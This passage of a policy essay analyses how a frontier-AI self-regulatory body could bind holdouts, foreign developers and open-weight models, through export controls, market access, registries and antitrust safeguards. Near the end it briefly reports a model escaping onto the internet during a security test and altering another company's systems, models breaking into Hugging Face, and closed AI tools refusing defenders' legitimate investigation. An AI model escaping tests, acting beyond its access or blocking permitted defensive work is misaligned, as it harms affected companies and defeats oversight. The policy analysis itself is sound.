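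The letter's effect did not depend on whether Anthropic belonged to any organization, had government contracts or owned its data centers. A developer that sold $1 billion a month, all of it from the restricted models, would lose more than $600 million in 19 days without them, more than the last holdout in the example gains from a release. A believable threat of such a letter could therefore persuade a holdout to join. Kessler came close to making such a threat in July, when he told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for new models.

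The legal basis is less secure. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter, a provision that lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security and another that lets it require a license for exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology, and the bureau's published opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 held that using software remotely was not an export. The House voted to give the bureau power over remote access, which also suggests that the bureau lacked it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, but the department backed down early, which may leave the question unsettled.

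A developer could also prepare for the next letter by verifying nationality when customers sign up, so that it could keep serving Americans. Americans lost access to the two models in June only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones. Export controls would be weaker still against a developer that used a model only in-house and employed only Americans, or against a foreign developer whose model contained no American technology.

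### The cost of acting by private letter

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to chip exporters about particular customers and does not publish them. Kessler told Congress that other departments review license applications but do not necessarily review these letters. Officials can therefore act within days of discovering a danger, faster than any SRO with hearings and appeals could.

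But other developers could not tell what Anthropic had done wrong or how to avoid the same treatment. Even after the department lifted the controls, it was unclear what had changed officials' minds, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). One commentator quoted by Fortune (2026) expected a "chilling effect" on research and thought foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. In August the administration reportedly completed its voluntary framework for new models but did not publish it. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only" in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

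Unpredictability also makes an SRO harder to build, because a developer has less reason to join and pay for tests if the department can still withdraw a model that passes them. Mayer Brown suggests that the bureau could instead publish a control specifying the technical features that worry it. The bureau could then exempt any developer whose model met the SRO's standards. Developers would know before training a model how to keep their foreign customers, and joining the SRO would be one way. They could still challenge the bureau's authority in court, and the government would need to check the SRO's decisions because they would affect who could sell abroad.

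### Insurance and voluntary agreements

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, 2026) proposes that AI developers form a mutual insurer. The insurer would enforce safety standards, fund shared safety research and have members review one another's accidents. Its authority would come from its contracts, as with the nuclear industry's mutuals.

A developer can escape by going without insurance. Suppose it has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage. A fair premium would be $100 million a year, plus the insurer's running costs. A very large company could save the premium and pay for an accident itself. A startup with $500 million in assets could lose only that much before going bankrupt, so it too might decline to insure the full $10 billion.

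The mutual could therefore compel membership only if someone else insisted on insurance. A hospital might refuse to use an uninsured model, or a lender might refuse to finance a data center for an uninsured developer. Allen (2026) warns in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that existing insurers are pulling back from AI. That could help a mutual recruit members, because developers whose customers demand cover would have fewer places to get it. But it could also lead customers to accept developers without cover.

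A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act relies even more on consent. In Thomas's version, developers would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and agencies could then require them in contracts. The agreement's protection from antitrust suits matters only to developers that want to cooperate, so a holdout would give up little by refusing to join. The agreement is more useful for producing a standard that federal agencies, cloud providers and insurers can adopt.

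### Which developers each method reaches

The table assumes that each method is in place and that nothing else obliges the developer to join.

| Method | Developer with its own data centers | Developer renting abroad | Developer with no public contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check by American cloud providers | No | Only if it rents from an American company | Yes, if it rents |
| Condition on chip exports | Only for data centers abroad | Yes, if the chips need a license | Only if it uses such chips |
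| Charge on computing power | Only if the law counts its own computers | Not if the computers are outside the law's reach | Pays, but need not obey |
| Federal contract condition | Yes, if it sells to the government | Yes, if it sells to the government | Only through customers that sell to the government |
| Export controls on models | Yes, if American | Yes, if American | Yes, if American |
| Mutual insurance | If customers or lenders insist | If customers or lenders insist | If customers or lenders insist |
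| Defense Production Act agreement | If it consents | If it consents | If it consents |

An American startup that rents its chips is the easiest firm to compel, because it needs a cloud provider for every large run and could not withstand a long interruption. xAI, whose parent company has computing power to rent out, could ignore a membership check by cloud providers and do without federal contracts. Only export controls would be likely to hurt it enough to make it join, but they have the weakest legal basis when used against AI models. Relying on the other methods would risk enrolling startups while the largest holdouts stayed out.

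A foreign developer with its own chips and no American government customers could escape every method in the table unless its customers or lenders insisted on insurance. The government could still act against those who supply its model in the United States, for example by banning cloud companies from hosting it without certification.

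## Reaching foreign developers through access to the market

A French AI developer that owns its chips can ignore an American cloud provider's membership check. American inspectors cannot enter its offices without French permission, and it may own no American property that could be seized if it refuses to pay a fine. But it probably wants American customers, and Congress can set requirements it must meet before selling to them, known as market-access conditions. The United States has imposed such a condition on foreign auditors for more than twenty years. The condition did not work in China until Congress also threatened the auditors' clients.

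### Foreign auditors and their Chinese clients

Companies whose shares trade on American exchanges must have an outside firm audit their accounts. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body under the SEC's supervision, inspects and disciplines those auditors. The U.S. Code's *Registration with the Board* makes it illegal for an unregistered firm to prepare, or help prepare, an audit report on such a company. A firm that applies to register must agree to supply any documents and testimony the PCAOB requests, and it must keep that agreement to stay registered.

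The U.S. Code's *Foreign public accounting firms* puts foreign auditors under the same rules as American ones. A foreign firm must also name an agent in the United States to receive legal papers, and an American auditor may rely on a foreign firm's work only if that firm agrees to produce its records. Foreign auditors resented American oversight and the prospect of registering twice, according to Compliance Week's *SEC Approves PCAOB Oversight of Foreign Auditors*. But a firm that refused to register would have had to give up its American-listed clients.

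Auditors in China had registered with the PCAOB, but the Chinese authorities kept it from inspecting them fully. Punishing the auditors would have achieved little, because they could not overrule their government.

The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on December 18, 2020, put pressure on the auditors' clients. If the PCAOB found that a foreign government was blocking its inspections, the SEC had to identify the companies that used the affected auditors. If it identified a company for three consecutive years, it had to ban trading in the company's shares, both on and off exchanges.

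The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. The finding covered dozens of accounting firms, according to Flook's *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations*. The list in the SEC's *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* grew to more than 170 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and PetroChina. Accounting Today's *Top PCAOB audit watchdog issues fresh warning on China inspections* put the number of companies facing delisting at about 200.

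China gave way before any company reached its third year. On August 26, 2022, its securities regulator and finance ministry signed an agreement with the PCAOB. As the PCAOB had demanded, it could choose which audits to inspect without consulting Chinese officials, see complete records and keep what it needed, and question anyone involved. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) reports that more than 30 of its staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They deliberately chose the kinds of audit that China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies. On December 15, the PCAOB withdrew its finding.

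Two weeks later, Congress cut the waiting period from three years to two. The SEC's *Staff Statement on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains that, under the amendment, obstruction by any foreign authority can also trigger the act. These changes came too late to explain the agreement, but they make breaking it riskier for China.

After the inspections, the PCAOB published its first reports on mainland Chinese and Hong Kong audit firms in May 2023. That November, it fined three China-based firms and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*.

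American officials still have doubts about the arrangement. In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, told a Senate committee that new PCAOB members would look into suspicions that China was gaming it, as Roland (2026) reported in *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*. In October the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, where he watched inspections in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first visit to the mainland by a head of the PCAOB. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) presents it as part of an effort to sustain the 2022 agreement. The PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* lists no finding in effect, so no company is moving toward a trading ban. The board must reconsider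 the question at least once a year.

### Why the threat worked, and whether it would work for AI

The PCAOB credits the 2020 act for its access. It has an interest in praising a law that gave it leverage, but the timing supports its claim, since it gained access within two years of the act after a long history of obstruction.

While only auditors were at risk, the Chinese government lost little by refusing inspections. The act threatened some of the country's largest companies, including state-owned ones. The ban was automatic, so Chinese officials could not talk the SEC out of it. The United States could enforce it without China's help because the trading took place in American markets. And the PCAOB was asking only to read records and question people, which was a small concession for keeping 200 companies listed.

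An AI developer's dependence on the American market varies much more. Suppose a foreign developer sells $1 billion a month and releases two models a year. As the last holdout in the example of the five developers, it would gain $800 million a year by skipping the month of testing. If a quarter of the foreign developer's sales are American, a ban costs it $3 billion a year, and it will accept the tests. If only 5 percent are American, the ban costs $600 million, and it may prefer to leave. (It would probably gain less than $800 million, because a developer barred from the United States could not take its rivals' customers there.)

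Market access therefore works best on developers that already sell a lot to Americans. A Chinese laboratory that earns nearly all its money at home would lose little if it were shut out of the American market.

Congress could instead threaten such a company's American share trading. Alibaba and Baidu both develop AI models, and both were on the SEC's list. They would worry more about losing that trading than about losing a small AI business. But the threat would also hurt American shareholders, who have nothing to do with how the companies test models, and it would not affect a privately owned laboratory.

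### Letting foreign brokers in without FINRA

The United States treats foreign brokers more leniently. Rule 15a-6, which the SEC adopted in 1989, exempts some of them from registering and therefore from joining FINRA.

The eCFR's *Exemption of certain foreign brokers or dealers* lets a foreign broker carry out trades that American customers request unprompted. To solicit business from an American institution, such as a bank, insurer or fund, the foreign broker generally has to work through a registered American broker, which the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Rule 15a-6 and Foreign Broker-Dealers* (2013) calls a chaperone. The chaperone keeps the records, safeguards the customer's money and securities, and joins the foreign broker's calls unless the customer has more than $100 million in assets. It also receives legal papers on the foreign broker's behalf, including those from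 an SRO.

If a country's laws stop one of these brokers from giving the SEC information, the SEC can withdraw the chaperone exemption from a whole class of that country's brokers. Other firms are then penalized for their government's refusal, as they are under the 2020 act. But here the SEC can choose not to impose the penalty, so a foreign government has more reason to test whether it will.

A chaperone would be useful for AI because an American company that offered a foreign model could keep records of how customers used it and answer the SRO's questions. But the exemptions for large institutions and unprompted customers would work badly. A large bank can judge whether a foreign broker is likely to cheat it, but that judgment doesn't protect strangers whom someone might harm with a foreign AI model. And almost everyone who uses a foreign chatbot seeks it out. SEC staff normally count a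 trade through a foreign broker's website as solicited, and an AI law would need a similar rule to stop the exemption for unprompted customers from covering most users.

### Europe's requirement for a local representative

The EU's AI Act requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint in writing a representative based in the EU before it puts a general-purpose model on the European market. The representative checks that the developer has prepared the required technical documents, keeps a copy for ten years and answers the Commission's requests. If it has reason to think the developer is breaking the law, it must resign and tell the Commission why. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses systemic risk.

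The representative gives the Commission someone to write to and a set of documents it can obtain. But the representative has no control over the developer, and may be slow to resign because the developer pays its fees. The Commission therefore has to use its other powers to put pressure on the developer. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can ask it to withdraw a model from the European market.

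The Commission has been able to impose these fines only since August 2, 2026, so there is little enforcement by which to judge the system. The hardest case would be a developer that had no European office or bank account and ignored both its representative and the fine. The Commission would then have to stop European companies from supplying the model. Thomas's American plan starts with the same kind of restriction.

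### Following one foreign model to its users

Thomas would bar American cloud hosts, resellers and deployers from providing access to a foreign model unless the SRO had certified the version offered in the United States. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, also suggests covering frontier models from any country, but does not explain how to stop a foreign model that has not passed.

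Suppose a French developer keeps its model's parameters private and never applies for certification. An American hospital wants to use the model to summarize patient records. If the hospital asks an American cloud company to host it, the company must refuse.

The hospital could instead sign a contract with the developer and send its requests to computers in France. No American cloud company would be involved, so the law would have to bind the hospital itself. Thomas's rule covers deployers that provide access to a model, but the hospital might argue that, as a customer, it provides access to nobody. A statute could avoid this argument by forbidding businesses to use an uncertified frontier model as well as to offer one.

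Next, an American software company wants to build the model into a product. Such companies usually buy access from a reseller that offers many developers' models through one connection. An American reseller would have to drop the French model. A reseller in Singapore could keep offering it, but the software company still could not lawfully offer the product to American customers.

Private users are much harder to reach:

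| User | Supplier | Can the American rule stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| American hospital | American cloud company | Yes, through the cloud company |
| American hospital | Developer's computers in France | Only if the law covers business use |
| American software company | American reseller | Yes, through the reseller |
| American software company | Reseller in Singapore | Yes, if the company offers the product to Americans |
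| Private user in Ohio | Developer's website | Only with blocking, which the user can evade |
| Private user in Germany | Developer's website | No |

Congress could make it harder for the user in Ohio to get the model by barring app stores from carrying the developer's app and card companies from processing its payments, though a determined user could still get around these measures. The user in Germany deals with no American company, and could use the model to attack an American power company's network.

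Thomas accepts that the rule would cover businesses better than individuals, but replies that businesses account for most use and much of the risk. That is a good answer to the worry that a faulty model might give thousands of hospitals bad advice, but a poor one for deliberate attacks, because a criminal may need only one account.

Certifying only the American version creates another gap, because the developer could add safeguards for American customers and sell the model without them everywhere else. The SRO could require the same safeguards worldwide for certification, but a developer with few American sales might then leave the American market.

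The law on foreign auditors suggests other conditions. The SRO could require the developer to name an American agent, agree in advance to supply its test records, and accept that it would lose its certification if it stopped cooperating. It could also require a deposit in an American bank. If the SRO fined the developer $20 million, it could take the money from the deposit instead of asking a French court for help.

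### Accepting another country's tests

Mutual recognition would leave inspections and fines to the developer's own government. French authorities would test a French developer's model, and the United States would accept the result. If France also accepted American results, each developer would face one set of tests, run by officials with the power to enter its offices.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) mentions international reciprocity agreements but describes only one direction, in which other countries would automatically accept models verified by the American body, the FARO. Thomas describes the acceptance as mutual. France has little reason to agree to a one-way arrangement, since its own developers would need American approval while American developers skipped the French tests.

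Google's paper would also make any company that had developed a frontier model a member of the FARO, and it does not exclude foreign companies. Thomas calls foreign membership "untenable". A French developer could therefore be a member of the FARO but not of the organization Thomas proposes.

Mutual recognition could make every country depend on the most careless tester. If ten countries accept one another's results and one of them approves every model, a developer could reach all ten markets by setting up a company there. The agreement could prevent this by assigning each model to the country where most of the work on it took place. Countries would also need a common minimum test and the right to retest a model that worried them.

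Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) cites as a precedent the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. A country that fell short could be blacklisted, which made financial business harder for it. An AI agreement could similarly include a list of countries whose tests the others no longer accepted. Developers in a listed country would have to pass a test in every market they wanted to enter, so they would press their own government to improve.

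The United States would need other countries to accept such a system. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all want the United States to set the terms for a body with international reach. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo are likely to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. The article proposes reserving seats for allied governments. Those seats would give a French developer some indirect influence, though its government might not share its views. They would do nothing to win over China, which has no clear reason to heed an American standards body, as ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* notes.

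### Protectionism and retaliation

Foreign developers will suspect that certification is really meant to protect American ones. Thomas's comparison with foreign companies listed in New York does not fully address this concern, because those companies' competitors do not run the SEC, whereas American developers would elect some of the AI SRO's governors. A foreign developer should at least face the same tests and deadlines as an American one and be able to appeal a refusal to the supervising agency.

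Equal treatment would also help in a trade dispute. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a country that has opened a sector to foreign firms generally has to treat them no worse than its own. The agreement has exceptions for matters such as health and national security, but the United States could use them more convincingly to defend a test of biological weapons risks than a rule that made foreign developers wait longer for results. Even a legal victory might not settle much, because the organization's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019 and the losing side can stall by appealing.

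Retaliation is probably the greater risk. During the dispute over auditors, China could not respond with a similar threat because it had no comparable group of American companies listed on its exchanges. In AI, the United States has more to lose. If the four American developers in the example made half their sales abroad, those sales would total $2 billion a month, compared with the $250 million that the foreign developer made in the United States, a quarter of its sales. Other countries could require American developers to obtain certificates from them too, and duplicate testing would then delay every release. Allies could avoid this by recognizing each other's certificates.

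### Secret tests and Chinese export law

A foreign developer doesn't need security clearances to have its model tested, because the SRO's own staff can hold them, as Google proposes. But if the SRO finds that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the details may be classified, and the developer would have to fix the fault without being given them.

The Council on Foreign Relations article suggests separating public ratings, findings that only the developer sees, and classified details. The French developer might learn that its model gave too much help with growing viruses, without seeing the questions that revealed it. It could then retrain the model and apply again. American officials might refuse to tell a Chinese developer even that much, because the developer would then learn what its model could do.

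Chinese law may push Chinese developers toward serving Americans directly from abroad, which Thomas's rule controls least well. China's draft export controls of October 2026 cover deploying restricted models overseas but exempt access through apps and programming interfaces. A Chinese developer could therefore keep serving Americans from computers in China, but might need permission to put the same model on an American cloud.

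American testers could still examine such a model through its interface. But the developer might later serve a different version, so the SRO would have to repeat the tests without warning, using ordinary customer accounts. The SRO might also want records of how the developer trained the model, and the Chinese government could refuse to let them leave the country. Congress could respond as it did over audits, by giving the Chinese government two years to allow access before American companies had to stop offering any Chinese model. That threat would work only if Chinese developers had enough American business customers for their government to care about losing them.

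## Covering models whose weights are public

A foreign developer that sells access to its model can lose its American customers, but a developer that publishes its weights (the trained parameters) may not have any customers, because anyone can download them and run the model for free.

In August 2025 OpenAI published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that a government agency can run them on computers cut off from the internet without dealing with OpenAI. If an SRO expelled OpenAI, the agency's copies would keep working. Expulsion would still hurt OpenAI, which also sells closed models, but a laboratory that only publishes weights would lose little. Thomas concludes that open-weight developers have no incentive to comply.

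Suspending the model would not work either. Once someone has downloaded a copy, the developer can no longer watch it for abuse, improve its safeguards or shut it down, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, which means training it a little more for a new purpose. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that Hugging Face offers thousands of versions whose makers deliberately removed the safeguards. Each has a new author, whom the original developer may not know. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), it is still unsettled who is responsible when someone modifies a published model to do harm.

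A law therefore has to put duties on others besides the developer. It could cover the site that offers the download, the cloud company that runs the model, the company that deploys it and the person who fine-tunes it.

### Testing before publication

A developer has complete control of a model until it publishes the weights, so the best time to require a test is before publication. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wants to require tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before any sufficiently capable model is released, whether open or closed. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes limiting how openly a developer may release a model based on the results of a risk assessment.

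The EU already treats the most capable open models much like closed ones. Its AI Act excuses developers of free, open-source models from some paperwork, including the technical documents that other developers prepare for regulators and for companies building on their models. Open-source developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. Their developers must meet the usual requirements for testing, incident reporting and security.

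Some of these duties lose their value once a model's weights are published. A developer can report an accident it hears about, but it cannot see how people use their copies of the model. Protecting the weights from theft is also pointless when anyone can download them.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the American government's voluntary framework for reviewing new models covers only closed ones and states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Officials told the industry in August that they might extend it to open models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026).

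Open models also need harsher tests. In its assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2, CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards. A model's refusal to help with a virus is therefore little evidence that it is safe. Testers need to remove the safeguards and find out what the model can do without them.

Such a rule does not reach a developer abroad that ignores it, or an employee who leaks the weights. It may also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

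### Download sites and cloud companies

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes banning models that fail a safety review. MacCarthy argues that a criminal would have to download a banned model from a platform like Hugging Face or run it on servers owned by a company like Amazon, and that American law applies to both kinds of company. The law could require download sites to refuse models that fail the review and to remove altered copies of them.

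MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that published weights spread around the world in minutes, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that a ban would drive dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not want them. But criminals might, and they would need only one copy from a foreign site. MacCarthy accepts that offshore sites are the real difficulty and hopes for an agreement with China.

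A cloud company's duty should depend on what it sells. If it offers ready-made access to a model, it knows which model it is running and can drop one that has failed. If it only rents out chips, it would have to look through a customer's private files to learn which model is running, so the law could reasonably require it only to ask the customer. Neither duty affects a company that runs models on its own computers.

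Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also favors focusing on the firms that provide access, though it opposes export controls that do not achieve their aims. According to Lawfare, the Trump administration reportedly considered a blunter measure, an executive order making American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order would base liability on a model's country of origin rather than on the danger it poses.

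### A registry of cleared models

Thomas puts most of the burden on American companies that deploy open-weight models. The supervising agency could test each model at public expense and add it to a registry if it passed. Companies would be allowed to deploy only registered models. Each company would sign a statement, with a penalty for lying, that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

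Public testing avoids a lot of duplication. If 200 companies want to use the same model and a full test costs $2 million, testing it separately would cost them $400 million in total, while the agency could test it once for $2 million.

Repairs are harder to fund. When a model fails, Thomas would let whoever submitted it propose a fix and pay for a second test. But if one company spends $3 million on this and the repaired model joins the registry, the other 199 can use it for free, so each company would rather wait for another to pay. The agency could let the first company recover part of its costs from later users.

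The signed statement also has a gap, because it covers only changes the deploying company made. A company that downloaded a model someone else had altered could sign it truthfully. The registry could fix this by recording a digital fingerprint of each cleared model, which is a short code calculated from the model's file. Altering even one parameter would change the code. A company whose copy matched the fingerprint would have nothing more to do, while one whose copy didn't match would have to state who had changed it and how, or send it for testing.

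A fingerprint cannot show whether a change to a model is harmless or dangerous. Fine-tuning a model for customer service, for instance, can accidentally weaken its safeguards. The law should therefore require a company that alters a capable model to check the safeguards again, because a promise about the company's intentions would not reveal such damage.

The statements would also give the government a record of which models companies use. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used in the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. One group of the report's recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running".

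Thomas does not specify how capable an open model must be before it needs clearance. Without a lower limit, the agency would have to test every student project on Hugging Face. Applying Thomas's membership threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss some very large open models, which may stay below it because they use few of their parameters at a time.

### The person who fine-tunes a model

A developer can attach conditions to its license, but many do not. OpenAI, for example, published its gpt-oss models under the Apache license. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) explains that this license and the similar MIT license do not let developers restrict use. It proposes better documentation, explicit acceptable-use policies, and licenses designed for AI models. These would help a company that wants to behave well. To enforce a license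 against anyone else, the developer would have to find the violator and sue, at its own expense, over a model it gave away.

Public law does little more. MacCarthy notes that removing safeguards can take minutes, which is far too little computation to trigger the EU's one-third rule. A legislature could instead ban the publication of highly capable models with their safeguards removed, except for approved research. People who removed safeguards privately would still be almost impossible to catch.

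### Where each duty binds

Kimi K3, from the Chinese startup Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot released it on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, found the model significantly weaker than the newest leading models at cyber tasks. If the testers had found a serious danger in the 11 days between the release and July 27, they would have had to persuade Moonshot not to publish the weights.

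Suppose an American startup fine-tunes K3 on medical questions and publishes its version. A hospital downloads it and runs it on a private server, and a hobbyist wants to run it at home. If the United States had adopted all the duties described above, they would apply as follows.

| Who has the model | Test before publication | Duty on download sites | Duty on cloud companies | Deployer's statement |
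|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Only if Moonshot or China cooperates | Yes, on American sites | No, if it uses its own or Chinese computers | No |
| Startup | Only if its version counts as a new model | Yes, on American sites | Yes, if it rents chips from an American company | Only if it also offers the model to customers |
| Hospital | No | Only when it downloads the model | No | Yes, if the law covers internal use |
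| Hobbyist | No | Only when downloading from an American site | No | No |

The hospital's server is private, but the hospital would probably sign the statement honestly because it has auditors, a license to operate and employees who might report it. The hobbyist has none of these reasons to comply.

A model's size gives some protection for now. If each parameter takes up half a byte, K3's weights fill 1.4 terabytes, and holding them takes 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. A hospital or a well-funded criminal group could buy those chips, but most hobbyists could not and would have to rent computers or choose a smaller model. At the same precision, gpt-oss-20b needs only about 10 gigabytes, which fits on a good home computer.

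### The case for leaving open models alone

Supporters of open models fear the cost of compliance. According to Axios, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security staff to get through a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle. A developer that gives its model away also has no sales to cover a fixed cost. Fortune (2026) reports that the investor David Sacks accuses Amodei of seeking strict rules that only Anthropic could easily meet.

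Thomas's registry addresses part of this objection, because the public pays for the first test and a government agency, not rival developers, writes the rules. Hassabis would instead put people from the open-source community on the standards body's board, according to Fortune (2026).

Supporters also argue that open models help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed AI tools, but they blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then ran the open model GLM-5.2 on its own computers and analyzed more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions, according to Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, but the example still supports the argument well.

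It also shows how a safety test could do harm. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks. A test that failed the model for this could have deprived Hugging Face of a tool it needed. GLM-5.2 also blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models in the comparison. Amodei thinks attackers have the advantage in biology, since a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly while a defense would take years. An enforcer should therefore judge cyber and biological abilities separately.

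In July, Nvidia and more than a hundred partners announced the Open Secure AI Alliance, which aims to make open AI safer without restricting it. Members contribute shared tools, such as Nvidia's software for testing and tracing AI agents and Hugging Face's format for storing weights safely. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) describes similar aims.

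The alliance's announcement calls for rigorous evaluation and clear rules against misuse, but includes no test that members must pass and no penalty for failing one. Its listed partners do not include Moonshot or Z.ai, the developer of GLM. They do include Hugging Face, Amazon and Microsoft, which control important ways of getting and running open models. If these three companies agreed to refuse models that failed a test, the alliance would have some power over developers outside it, though such an agreement could raise antitrust problems.

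### The case against an exemption

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July 24 letter whose signatories include Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, acknowledges that developers cannot control published weights and that altered versions are hard to trace. It opposes prohibiting open models. Amodei and MacCarthy also oppose a general ban, so the disagreement is over compulsory tests. The letter supports rigorous evaluation but calls for protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas testing before release is meant to find dangers before they cause harm.

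MacCarthy's best example against an exemption is Meta's Muse Spark. Version 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2. Under the federal framework, publishing them would exempt the new model from review, even though Meta could not withdraw it afterward. SAFA's first round may leave a similar gap, since 李 reports that it will probably omit Meta.

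If a promise to publish were enough to exempt a model, its developer could sell closed access for months and keep postponing the release of the weights. A legal exemption should therefore apply only once the weights are public.

The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026) argues that open and closed models need different checks because they have different lifecycles. That is a sound reason not to make open developers monitor users they cannot see, but they should still have to run the test before publication, which matters more when nobody can correct a mistake later.

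How urgent this is depends on how far open models trail closed ones, and estimates differ:

| Source | What it compares | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability since January | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, spring 2026 | Overall ability of China's DeepSeek V4 | About 8 months |

Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports the CAISI result. The choice of tests may explain some of the difference. *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have already seen, so private tests probably better measure how it handles new problems.

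The lag gives an enforcer some warning. If a closed model is first found able to help make a biological weapon in January, an open model could, by these estimates, do the same between May and November. A statute could exempt open models below that level of ability and let the supervising agency end the exemption for stronger ones as soon as the closed model fails its test. The agency would then have a few months to prepare tests and warn download sites before a comparable open model appeared.

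## Keeping incumbents from using membership to shut out rivals

If cloud companies and download sites refuse every model that an SRO has not cleared, a developer that the SRO turns down may be unable to stay in business. Its competitors would gain its customers, and those competitors may run the SRO.

Antitrust law gives the rejected developer some protection. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the rules of a private SRO are usually agreements among competitors. Courts judge most agreements under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. They condemn a few kinds, such as price-fixing, without this weighing, which is called "per se" treatment. A firm that wins a private suit collects three times its losses.

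An SRO therefore takes on more legal risk as membership becomes more necessary. If a purely voluntary body rejects one of the five developers in the example, that developer keeps its customers and has little to sue over. But if cloud companies serve only members, the same rejection could cost it $1 billion a month in sales.

### Refusing an applicant or cutting off an outsider

In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the defendant was a cooperative of more than 1,200 newspapers that shared news only with each other. A newspaper could join easily if it competed with no member. If a competing member objected, the applicant needed a majority vote of the membership and had to pay a tenth of everything the members in its market had paid the cooperative since 1900. The Chicago Sun, a new rival of the Chicago Tribune, could not get in.

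The Supreme Court held that these rules broke the Sherman Act, even though other news agencies existed. The cooperative could still choose its members, but it could no longer consider how an applicant would affect the business of existing ones. An AI body's rules should contain the same ban and keep an applicant's competitors from voting on its application. Newcomers should also pay the same dues as everyone else. A fee based on what Google and OpenAI had already spent on the body would closely resemble the newspapers' entry payment.

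Harold Silver, a Dallas securities dealer, did not belong to the New York Stock Exchange but had private telephone lines to firms that did. In 1959 the exchange ordered those firms to cut the lines. It gave Silver no warning or hearing, and refused to tell him why when he asked. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Supreme Court accepted that the exchange had to police its members' dealings with outsiders, but held that it could not use that duty to justify a boycott without telling Silver the charges and letting him answer them. A body that can make its members stop serving an outsider therefore owes the outsider notice, reasons and a hearing, as it would a member.

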